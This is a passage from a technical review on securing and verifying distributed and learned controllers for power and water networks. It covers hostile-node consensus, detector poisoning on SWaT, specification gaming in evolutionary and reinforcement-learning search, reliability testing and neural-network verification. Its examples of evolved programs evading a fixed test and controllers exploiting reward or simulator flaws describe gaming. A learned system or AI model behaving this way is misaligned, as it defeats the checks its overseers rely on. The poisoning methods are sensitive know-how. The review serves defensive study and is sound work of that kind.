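In many distributed schemes, controllers agree on a shared number by repeatedly averaging their values. A single hostile controller can exploit this to set the value for the whole group. Suppose four honest controllers start at 10 and a fifth, controlled by an attacker, always broadcasts 14. All five receive one another's values. If each honest controller moves to the average of the five values at every step, the four go to 10.8 and then to 11.44. Their distance from 14 shrinks by a fifth each time, so after 20 steps they have reached 13.95.

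The usual remedy is to discard extreme values before averaging. An engineer chooses F, the number of hostile neighbours that each controller should tolerate. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes a procedure in which each controller drops up to F of the values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F of those below, starting with the lowest, then averages the rest with its own. With F = 1, the honest controllers in the example drop the 14 and stay at 10. If they had started at 9, 10, 10 and 11, they would move to 10, 10.3, 10.3 and 10.3. A cleverer attacker could broadcast 10.8, which some of them would keep, but could not push the result outside the range from 9 to 11.

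The controllers also need enough suitably placed links, and the standard measure of this is r-robustness. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two groups of controllers with no members in common, at least one group contains a controller with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The procedure is guaranteed to work if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) notes that it fails on some networks that are only 2F-robust. A network of five controllers that are all linked to one another is 3-robust, which is just enough for one hostile controller (F = 1), but a network of four linked in the same way is only 2-robust.

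*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) points out that many links alone do not guarantee agreement. For example, two groups of ten controllers might start at 10 and 12, with each controller receiving values from everyone in its own group and one partner in the other. With F = 1, every controller drops its partner's value as extreme, so the groups never agree, even without an attacker.

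Controllers on a feeder naturally communicate with the next controller in each direction, which makes the network only 1-robust, so it has no guaranteed protection against even one hostile controller. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that the required robustness may be hard to achieve in practice. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) reduces the number of links needed by having controllers relay values over several steps.

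Discarding extremes is also unsuitable for quantities that vary between sites, such as voltage. Grid frequency is nearly the same everywhere, so an outlying value is probably wrong. But the controller at the far end of a feeder may report an extreme voltage because it is the only site with a problem, and the other controllers would then ignore the most important reading.

### Detection results on water systems

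Researchers mostly test detectors on a few public datasets. One comes from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore, and covers 51 signals over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. According to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), the attackers usually did not hide the effects, which makes detection easier. Another, from the BATADAL contest, has hourly data from a model town's water network, including a year of normal operation for training and 14 attacks. According to *PIA* (2026), these attacks lasted 24 to 110 hours, and most hid their effects by replaying old readings or shifting new ones.

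*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reports an average F1 score of 0.82 to 0.85 for its detectors on SWaT. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack time that the detector flags. If the two shares were equal, both would be about 84 per cent.

Some studies use "point adjustment", which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. One correct alarm during a ten-hour attack, recorded every second, then counts as 36,000 correct alarms. BATADAL's scoring has a different weakness. It averages a score for detection speed and a score for accuracy. The accuracy score is the average of the shares of attack time and normal time that the detector classifies correctly. A detector in permanent alarm gets 1 for speed and 0.5 for accuracy, so it scores 0.75 even though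 it can't distinguish an attack from normal operation.

A detector that works well on one recording may also become less reliable as the plant changes. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five detectors on three testbeds: SWaT, WADI (water distribution) and HAI (an industrial testbed with thermal processes). They set each detector's threshold so that 1 per cent of normal training readings would exceed it. On the later SWaT recording, four detectors flagged about 80 per cent of normal moments. The fifth, GeCo, which derives its own model of the process, flagged 1.3 per cent.

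Ordinary drift can look like a permanent attack. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) left SWaT's chemical sensors out of its training data because their baselines had moved by as much as 18 standard deviations between recordings.

A detector can respond to changing controllers by continually relearning what is normal. Shi and colleagues tried this with hourly updates based on a 12-hour window of recent data, pausing the updates when many alarms were active. They measured the chance that a random moment during an attack gets a higher score than a random normal moment, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

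| Detector and recording | Without relearning | With relearning |
|---|---|---|
| GDN on WADI | 0.450 | 0.785 |
| FuSAGNet on SWaT | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| NSIBF on WADI | 0.886 | 0.823 |
| GDN on HAI | 0.889 | 0.835 |
| GeCo on SWaT | 0.887 | 0.518 |

Relearning made the score worse in all eight cases where the residuals had stayed near their training level, and better in four of the seven where they had drifted. SWaT includes a ten-hour attack, long enough for some detectors to learn it as normal. Across all 15 cases, the average score was 0.751 without relearning and 0.759 with it. The average rose to 0.809 when Shi and colleagues relearned only in the seven cases with drift, but they chose these after looking at the whole recording, which a utility cannot do in advance. On a set of chemical batch processes, relearning helped in only 5 of the 17 cases selected by the same rule.

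Adjusting the threshold was sometimes enough. After this adjustment, one detector on SWaT caught 71 per cent of attack time and flagged 3.3 per cent of normal time, which is still about 48 minutes of false alarms a day. A utility with 100 such detectors would, on average, have about three in false alarm at any moment.

### Poisoning a detector or controller that learns

An attacker can exploit relearning. Suppose a detector accepts tank levels within 10 centimetres of the level it has learned as normal, and relearns that level every day. Forged readings that shift by 5 centimetres a day never trigger the alarm, but after 20 days the detector accepts a level that is wrong by a metre.

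Kravchik and colleagues simulated such poisoning on SWaT data for seven attacks that falsify a tank's level, some of which would make the tank overflow. The simulated attacker controlled one sensor, knew everything about the detector and had to avoid alarms during the poisoning as well as during the attack itself. The simpler of two poisoning methods succeeded for all seven attacks with the shortest detection window, which compared two consecutive readings, and for six with longer windows.

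*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reported earlier that year that poisoning worked for only four of ten SWaT attacks, a more reassuring result. Adding two related sensors to the detector's model blocked three attacks completely. The more physically linked signals a detector uses, the more of them an attacker must falsify consistently. Kravchik and colleagues' detectors each used only three or four signals, which may explain part of the difference.

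Kravchik and colleagues also found three defences that worked. Lowering the alarm threshold made several attacks fail, and on SWaT they could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer windows made poisoning harder and reduced the F1 score by only 2 to 4 per cent. The third defence was to run a short-window detector and a long-window detector together. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 62 poisoned samples to mislead the pair, compared with 8 for the short-window detector alone and 5 for the long-window one. Many of the artificial attacks needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, which would take time and give operators a chance to notice. The study tested these defences only in simulation.

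Poisoned data can do more damage in a controller than in a detector, because the controller acts on what it has learned. Suppose a forged record shows that opening a valve by 10 per cent adds 5 litres a second to the flow, when it really adds 10. The record looks normal, because a valve half as effective would produce the same record. A controller that learns from it will open the valve twice as far as it should.

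*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proved that no program can reliably detect such poisoning from the data alone. Extra sensors don't remove the problem if nobody has an independent model of how their readings should be related. In the pipe example, the test works because an engineer knows that the two flows must add up to the third. A controller that learns its entire model from data has no such independent rule to check against. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that poisoned records can lead a designer to produce a controller that makes the plant unstable.

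The harm from tampering depends on how much of the controller can change. Forged voltages could push the gain of Dong and Cui's self-tuning inverters to the end of its permitted range but not beyond it, whereas a large neural network has no such simple limit. Research on defences has been slow. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of attacks on grid software, found that papers on poisoning offered new defences less often than papers on deceiving an already trained model.

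### Checking software that is meant to change

A utility can check a fixed program by calculating its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This can expose sabotaged firmware, as in the Polish attacks, or altered control programs like those a US water utility found in 2026. *SRLR* (2025) uses symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit data, to recover a field controller's logic. Neither method alone can distinguish tampering from legitimate learning, which also changes the controller's logic.

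The procedure by which a self-adapting controller learns stays fixed even as its control rule changes. A utility can hash this procedure and log the starting rule, all the training data and every change. It can then rerun the learning on another computer and check that it gets the same rule. The log is small enough to store easily. For a controller with 100,000 weights of four bytes each, daily copies take up about 150 megabytes a year. The rerun reveals whether someone changed the weights directly, provided that the controller cannot overwrite the log and the calculation gives identical results on both machines. It doesn't reveal false training data.

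Digital signatures on updates have a similar limit. The manufacturer signs an update with a secret key, and the controller installs it only if the signature is valid. This stops an intruder who can reach the controller but doesn't have the key. But if the manufacturer trains a new rule on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid. The log is more help here, because engineers can use it to return the controller to an earlier rule. After slow poisoning they may have to go back months, since the first false readings were probably too small to notice.

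False data is easier to expose with sensors that an attacker cannot reach in the same way as the originals. Kravchik and colleagues warn that backup sensors often share a location, protection and supplier with the originals, so they protect against faults but not attackers. A flow meter at the next site, with its own communication link, gives better evidence about a tank's level than a second level sensor beside the first.

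A utility can also test its readings by making small changes that an attacker cannot predict. If an operator briefly slows a pump by 2 per cent at a random time, the real flow dips, but a replayed recording would not show the dip. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that this does not help against the most capable attackers, who can add a carefully chosen error to the live readings instead of replacing them, so the dip still appears.

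Deliberately varying its commands also helps a controller recover from poisoned training data. In Shinohara and colleagues' design, the controller starts with only the records the utility has stored securely. Once its commands have varied enough, it uses new measurements to reconstruct the records that an attacker could have changed, then returns to full control. The utility doesn't have to protect every record, but the protected ones must contain enough information to determine the whole system's state, and the new measurements must be genuine.

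## How can a learned or evolved strategy be tested before use?

Genuine data can also produce a bad controller. Training and evolutionary search both keep whatever scores best in a simulator, and a high score can come from a flaw in the simulator or the scoring rather than good control. Engineers therefore need to find out why a controller scores well.

### High scores for the wrong reason

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolutionary search surprised the researchers running it. In one, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes on the cable that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. Programs scored higher for putting less force on the aircraft and pilot. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They braked so violently that the force was too large for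 the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

A second case involves digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones, but copying speeds still rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the inputs random, programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed by luck. The programs did not intend to deceive; deletion left the fast ones that the test could not detect. A utility that keeps retraining a controller until it passes a fixed test applies the same kind of selection.

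The collection cannot show how common such failures are, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions. But a search could exploit simulations of power and water systems in similar ways. Suppose a search scores pump schedules by one day's electricity cost, and a tank starts the day with 1,000 cubic metres above its minimum. If pumping takes half a kilowatt-hour per cubic metre, a schedule that leaves the tank at its minimum at midnight saves 500 kilowatt-hours, and the simulation ends before anyone runs short. Engineers therefore usually require the tank to finish the day at least as full as it started. A search could also exploit a default setting in EPANET, the EPA's widely used water simulator, under which customers receive all the water they want even where the calculated pressure is below zero. If the search counted energy and delivered volume but ignored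 pressure, it could save money by switching off pumps that customers need.

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained to correct voltages on a simulated 200-bus grid with 17 tap-changing transformers. In 2,605 of 10,000 test cases, it moved all 17. Tap changers wear out with use, but the reward did not penalise moving them. When the researchers added a bonus for each device left alone, the controller made fewer changes. Training can also omit constraints. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid controllers, agents trained without explicit overload limits violated them.

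Some flaws in a reward appear only when two goals conflict. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to hold voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times nominal while reducing losses. In their printed formula, the penalty for a voltage violation is the product of the distances from the two limits, divided by 100. A site at 1.08 is 0.01 above the upper limit and 0.11 above the lower one, so the penalty for leaving it there is about 0.00001 points. An action that corrects the voltage but raises losses by 2 per cent is penalised 100 points, so the formula favours leaving the overvoltage alone. In practice the controller corrected nearly all violations, presumably because the same action could usually reduce losses too, which is rewarded with more than 50 points. Average performance over ordinary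 days would therefore not reveal the flaw.

Simulators also contain deliberate shortcuts, which a strategy can exploit. *Data-driven Linearization of Operational Dynamics of Soft Open Points* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning needs a simulator that is reasonably accurate and fast enough for the available time. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a simulator of soft robots saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, their undersides sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them along without effort. Similarly, a feeder simulator that calculates only settled voltages every five minutes cannot penalise a controller that makes the voltage swing every few seconds.

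Training on real equipment avoids the need for a simulator but can make the result depend on that equipment. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a reconfigurable chip and scored every candidate by its behaviour on the chip itself. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible error. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output, so they presumably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with neighbouring cells.

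When Thompson loaded the same design into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. The original design worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range that occurred during evolution, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Thompson proposed scoring future candidates on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The equivalent for an inverter or pump controller would be to train it on many feeders or pumps, including old and badly calibrated ones.

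### Scenarios and layouts the controller has not met

The easiest check is to run the finished controller on data not used in its training. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an agent on a single well-chosen scenario for a 14-bus grid. They then tested it on 1,000 other scenarios, each a week long, and it kept the grid running in 965. This is impressive generalisation from training on a single week, but it still means a failure about every 29 weeks, which would be unacceptable in a controller acting alone. The researchers proposed the agent as a source of suggestions for operators.

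The test data must also differ from the training data. Diao and colleagues collected snapshots of the grid every five minutes, made additional copies, shuffled the data and kept a fifth for testing. Even with only two copies of each snapshot, about 80 per cent of the test set would have an exact copy in the training set. Most of the rest would have a nearly identical snapshot there, taken five minutes earlier or later. Such a test can detect failed training, but it is a poor guide to how the controller would perform in a new season. Holding out entire weeks, or the hottest and coldest days of the year, would be more informative.

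A model of a grid always contains errors, so Shi and colleagues also trained controllers on deliberately wrong versions of the 200-bus grid and tested them on the correct one. In the worst version, every line's impedance (its opposition to current) was wrong by up to 20 per cent. The controllers still corrected the voltages, mostly with a single action, but they were worse at minimising losses.

Shi and colleagues then used a model of the New England transmission grid, with about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches (lines and transformers). They trained a controller on 20 selected outages, each removing one or two branches, and tested it on ten new ones. In all 5,000 test scenarios, it removed every voltage violation in one action. They consider such controllers suitable for managing real grids, but these tests are too narrow to support that conclusion. The scenarios combine many patterns of demand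 with only ten outages, while a grid with 3,400 branches has nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of outages. If the ten had been a random sample, ten successes would still be compatible with failure in up to 26 per cent of outages. Shi and colleagues chose them for variety and difficulty, which makes the result somewhat stronger, but there is no way to calculate by how much.

The same caution applies to the regional controllers of de Mol and colleagues. In their harder tests on the 14-bus grid, the simulated opponent could disconnect only four specific lines of the 20, so surviving those tests is evidence only about the loss of those four lines.

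### Searching for failures

Random scenarios rarely include the worst combination of events. If a controller fails in one in a million sequences of events, testers need about three million random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail at least once. An automated search can be much quicker because it uses near misses to choose which scenarios to try next.

The method, which engineers call falsification, measures how close each run came to breaking a rule. If a tank must never exceed nine metres and its highest level in one run was 8.2, the margin is 0.8 metres. A program varies the starting level, the demand and the sensor errors, keeps the variations that reduce the margin, and repeats until the margin is negative, meaning the rule was broken, or time runs out.

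*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) looks for failures in field-controller code that runs a simulated water tank. The code takes one of several branches each time it runs, and a branch that looks harmless may cause an overflow many cycles later. With three branches and 20 cycles, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. The tool calculates bounds on the physical outcome for whole groups of sequences at once, discards the groups that are certain to be safe, and directs the search to the rest. In tests on the tank and a car-engine controller, this reduced the time to find a failure by up to 98 per cent.

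The adversary can itself be a learned agent. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that grid agents struggled to adapt when lines were disconnected. It describes training an adversary to expose such weaknesses and then training the grid agent against it.

Falsification can also exploit flaws in the simulator, because it is the same kind of search as evolution, so engineers have to check whether each failure could happen on the real network. Finding a failure doesn't show how often it would occur, because the search deliberately visits unlikely conditions. When the search finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may have missed a failure. Only a proof over all inputs, which formal verification attempts, can rule out a missed failure, and then only for the model. Any retraining also means repeating the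 search, because the adversary learned the weaknesses of the old rule.

### From the laboratory to live equipment

The next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, puts the controller on the computer that will run it in the field. Engineers connect that computer to a simulator that calculates the network's response in real time and produces the electrical signals that real sensors would send. This can reveal slow processors, late messages, rounding errors and wrongly scaled inputs. For example, if the wire to a ten-metre tank's level sensor breaks, the zero signal converts to a level of minus 2.5 metres, a value that simulated tanks don't produce and that won't have appeared in any controller's training. Jin lists integration with existing equipment among the open problems for learned grid controllers, because most of that equipment predates such controllers. The main limitation of hardware-in-the-loop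 testing is speed, because simulating an hour of operation takes an hour.

In shadow running, the new controller receives live measurements and calculates commands, but the existing controller continues to run the equipment. Engineers compare the two sets of commands and examine the largest disagreements. This exposes the new controller to real noise, missing readings and unusual days without risk to customers. But the network never responds to its commands. The two inverters that were stable alone but unstable together would therefore both pass. Each would read a slightly high voltage and calculate a sensible correction, and the growing swings begin only when both corrections take effect.

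The controller therefore needs a trial period with limited authority. A utility might let it adjust the voltage set point on one feeder, during working hours, by at most one volt from the existing controller's value. An instability would then appear in the records as a small, regular swing instead of causing damage. However, the trial would not show how the controller handles an emergency when it can use its full range of action.

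A small trial can also miss effects that depend on how many devices use the strategy. For example, a droop gain that is stable for one inverter can be unstable for ten. The utility therefore has to expand the trial in steps and check whether the system settles more slowly as each group joins.

Full service should begin with the old controller still installed, so that staff can switch back. Only this stage can include every condition the network experiences, but some of those conditions depend on rare weather. A controller could run in Texas for ten years without a freeze like the one in February 2021.

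### What failure-free hours can prove

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability of no failures in n hours is then e^(−λn). If a trial of n hours ends without a failure, the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

To show that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months), a utility needs 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000 hours. If engineers then change the controller to remove the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the earlier hours came from a different controller.

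Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take at the reliability expected of aircraft systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether engineers could count a program's record of improvement as evidence of its reliability. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first correction and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 corrections, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that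 engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims of reliability.

Most controllers in power and water networks don't need to meet the aircraft standard. A faulty regulator that gives a street low voltage for an hour is a nuisance, and one such failure in 10,000 hours may be tolerable. The standard has to be much higher where a wrong command could start a cascade of failures or contaminate drinking water, and testing alone cannot show that a controller meets it.

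Slow controllers can be tested in simulation much faster than they run in service. A pump controller that decides once an hour makes 30,000 decisions in 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years. If a simulator needs a tenth of a second for each decision, the whole trial takes 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems can be tested this way, but warn that such systems often need longer to calculate each decision, and that somebody must also determine whether each answer was right. The trial measures the failure rate only in the simulator, so if a learned controller was trained to exploit a flaw there, the test will count the exploit as a success every time. The simulated demand must also vary as much as real demand does over three and a half years.

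The calculation gives the weakest assurance for controllers that keep changing. If a controller adopts a new rule every week, each rule gets at most 168 hours of service, and even a week without failures is compatible with an average of one failure every 56 hours. Earlier weeks count as evidence only to the extent that the new rule can be shown to behave like the old ones.

A utility could assess the weekly updates instead, counting each as a trial that yields a good or a bad rule. After 52 good updates in a row, the chance that the next is bad could still be as high as 5.6 per cent, or about three bad updates a year. This also assumes that a week of service is enough to expose a bad rule, yet a rule that mishandles heatwaves would count as good if it ran only in mild weather.

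### Why more units may not mean more evidence

A trial of 1,000 inverters accumulates 30,000 operating hours in 30 hours. For faults that strike inverters independently, such as a worn component, this is as good as running one machine that never ages for 30,000 hours. It provides very little evidence about a mistake in a rule that all the inverters share, because they have all run in the same 30 hours of weather. If the rule fails in freezing conditions, a trial on a warm day will not reveal the mistake, however many units take part, and all the inverters will fail together when the cold arrives.

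Different software in each unit would help less than one might expect, because the programs may make errors together. If three separately written programs voted on every command, and each made independent errors once in a million decisions, two or more would be wrong together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Programmers who work separately tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Similarly, controllers trained separately in the same simulator could share its flaws, even if they started from different random weights.

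Testing cannot easily establish that programs fail independently either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and assuming independence would then give a failure rate several hundred times too low.

### What has run in service

The best-documented trial of a learned controller on a large grid took place in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, where Diao and colleagues installed one in the provincial grid company's control centre in November 2019. Every five minutes, it read the state of a network of 45 substations and about 100 lines around the city of Zhangjiagang and chose voltage set points for 12 generators at five power plants. Each decision took less than 20 milliseconds. The company's engineers ran three training processes in parallel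 and updated them twice a week.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the system processed 7,249 snapshots. Of these, 1,019 contained voltage violations. The system removed the violations completely in 1,014 and reduced them in the other five. Average losses fell by 3.6 per cent. The system produced valid controls for 99.41 per cent of all snapshots and failed to do so for about 43. The snapshots represent roughly 600 hours, so it failed about once every 14 hours.

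These figures come from simulations on live data, so they are evidence from shadow running. The paper gives no results from generators that carried out the commands. At the end of 2020, a pilot that let a learned controller switch capacitors and reactors directly in a small zone was still under way. With updates twice a week, no version would have been in use for more than about 84 hours. Even if a version ran that long without failing, its underlying failure rate could still have been as high as one every 28 hours. The Jiangsu controller was learned and regularly retrained, but it was fully centralised.

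South Bend, Indiana, has used distributed control for much longer, though without learning. Like many older American cities, it has combined sewers, which carry rain and sewage in the same pipes and overflow into the river during storms. The city installed more than a hundred sensors in 2008 and automatic valves a few years later. The valve controllers exchange data and in effect trade space in the main pipe, using rules written by engineers, so that the system holds water where there is room. Overflow volume fell by about 70 per cent, or roughly a billion gallons a year.

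Part of that improvement came from the sensors, which showed staff where blocked pipes were causing overflows even in dry weather, and part may reflect differences in rainfall from year to year. The result is still stronger evidence than a simulation, because the controllers moved real valves through many storms. Overflows were common enough before the project that a few years of records could show a clear change, but those records are much weaker evidence about rare failures, such as several valves closing wrongly in an extreme storm.

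The trial at Basalt Vista, an affordable housing development in Colorado, was much smaller. In 2019, the laboratory then called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and the local utility, Holy Cross Energy, equipped four homes with controllers for solar panels, batteries, car chargers and other appliances. NREL had first tested the system on similar equipment in its laboratory. The home controllers repeatedly used live measurements to solve small optimisation problems, and a coordinating signal kept their combined effect within the limits of the local network. The scheme is therefore partly distributed, and its control method was designed by engineers rather than learned.

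| Deployment | Was the rule learned? | Where decisions were made | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | Yes, with updates twice a week | Control centre | Shadow running, with a small live pilot under way in 2020 |
| South Bend | No | Valve controllers that exchange data | Years of full service |
| Basalt Vista | No | Home controllers with a coordinating signal | Live trial in four homes |

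None of the three combined a learned rule with distributed decisions, so they provide no field evidence on whether separately trained controllers would interfere with one another, as three battery controllers did in simulation. Detecting this would require a trial with several learned controllers on one feeder, each with enough authority to affect the others' voltage.

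## What can formal verification prove about a learned controller?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. It can rule out failures that testing would miss, but only for the model, property and range engineers have written down.

Suppose a controller adjusts the pumps of a water tank once an hour. It reads x, the distance in metres between the level and its target, and corrects 80 per cent of that distance, but never more than half a metre in an hour. Unexpected demand can move the level by another 10 centimetres either way. The model of the plant is then

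x(t+1) = x(t) − c(x(t)) + w(t),

where c is the controller's correction and w is the effect of unexpected demand. The property might be that the level never reaches the overflow pipe, 1.5 metres above the target. The range might include every starting level within a metre of the target and every w between −0.1 and 0.1. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual form of the problem for a single network: whenever the input meets a precondition, the output must meet a postcondition.

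### Bounding a small network

Each layer of a typical neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each number through the calculation.

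Interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds even for a tiny network. Suppose two neurons both calculate relu(x), and the network outputs their difference, which is always zero. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does each neuron's output. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the neurons' shared input, so it allows one to output 1 while the other outputs 0. It therefore bounds the difference between −1 and 1, which is correct but nearly useless.

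Splitting the range tightens the bounds. The bounds are −0.5 and 0.5 for x between 0 and 0.5, and also for x between 0.5 and 1, so halving the range halves the error. Ten rounds of halving give 1,024 pieces and bounds within 0.001 of zero. A method called branch and bound saves work by splitting only the pieces whose bounds don't yet prove the property.

Another improvement is to enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) is x, so the difference between the two neurons is x − x = 0 without splitting. If x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies on or above the line 0.5x and on or below the line 0.5x + 0.5. The difference is then at most (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x = 0.5, half of what interval arithmetic gives. Splitting the range of x at zero removes the remaining error, because both neurons output 0 when x is negative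 and x when it is positive.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual sequence. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds once for the whole range, and if these are too loose, it starts branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once. The α refers to the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds, and the β to a method of splitting by whether a neuron is on or off. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

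### Proofs about behaviour over time

Each correction a controller makes changes its next reading, so a bound on one output does not show that a tank is safe for a week. Reachability analysis accounts for this by starting with the whole range of possible water levels, calculating a range that must contain every level an hour later, and repeating the calculation from that range. For the tank, the result depends heavily on the type of bound.

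| Hours elapsed | Largest deviation from target, interval arithmetic | Largest deviation from target, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 1.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 2.20 m | 0.22 m |
| 3 | 2.80 m | 0.14 m |

Interval arithmetic includes cases where the level is high and the correction goes in the wrong direction, so it cannot rule out an overflow even in the first hour. Linear bounds account for the downward correction that a high level causes, and here they give the exact answer. They also prove safety for an unlimited time, because every possible level after an hour is inside the starting range. The same calculation therefore applies to each following hour, and the deviation never exceeds a metre.

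*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) combines a simulation of the physical system that has guaranteed error bounds with a bounding method for its neural controller. Such methods can still accumulate error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares a new method with an established tool that propagates simple shapes, on a simulated rover that had to avoid an obstacle. The region that the established tool could not declare safe was 1.9 times as large as the new method's when looking half a second ahead, and 3.2 times as large at two and a half seconds.

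Lin and colleagues divided the possible states into a fine grid and worked backwards from collisions to calculate which grid points could lead to one under the worst possible errors. They also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid point with a conventional controller, but these missed many of the unsafe starting points that the calculation found.

A stability proof shows that a system returns to its resting point after a disturbance. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Physical energy is often a good choice, because a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. For the tank without unexpected demand, V = x² works, where x is the water level's distance from the target. If the level starts 1.5 metres above the target, it falls to 1 metre above it in an hour, and V falls from 2.25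 to 1. V falls by an even larger fraction closer to the target, so it loses more than half its value every hour from any starting level within 1.5 metres of the target. With unexpected demand, the level cannot settle exactly at the target, but it ends up within 12.5 centimetres of it.

For a learned controller, V is often a neural network too, and a verifier has to check that it falls. Li and colleagues check this within a box of possible states. For every state in the box where V is below some level ρ, V must fall by a fixed fraction and the next state must still be in the box, because the system could otherwise leave the box while V is falling. If this holds, the system returns to rest from every such state. If the check fails, engineers can add the counterexample to the training data and train again, or include the verifier's bounds in the training. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the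 second approach produced a controller that took a fifth of the time to verify.

### Results for power grids

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, trained controllers for wind turbines that support the frequency of a small diesel-powered grid. The controllers imitate an optimiser that knows each disturbance in advance, and the training enforces a Lyapunov condition on a linear model with four variables: the diesel generator's speed, mechanical power and valve position, and one turbine's rotor speed. Kamal and colleagues then simulated a 33-node microgrid in much more detail, including a case with several machines, and report that frequency stayed close to the chosen limits. The proof therefore applies to a much simpler system than the one simulated, and it shows only that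 the frequency settles, without limiting how far it falls first.

Researchers have verified much larger networks for a simpler task. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator outputs within the limits on voltages, lines and generators. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the resulting voltage at every bus from the demand at every bus, for any demand between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. Each network had three hidden layers. Giraud and colleagues trained one version in the ordinary way and another with a penalty on the worst violation that linear bounds allowed. They then used α,β-CROWN to find a guaranteed upper limit on how far any voltage could fall outside its permitted range. The table gives violations as a share of nominal voltage.

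| Buses | Neurons per layer | Search time limit | Guaranteed limit, ordinary training | Guaranteed limit, with penalty | Worst found in 5,000 tests, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
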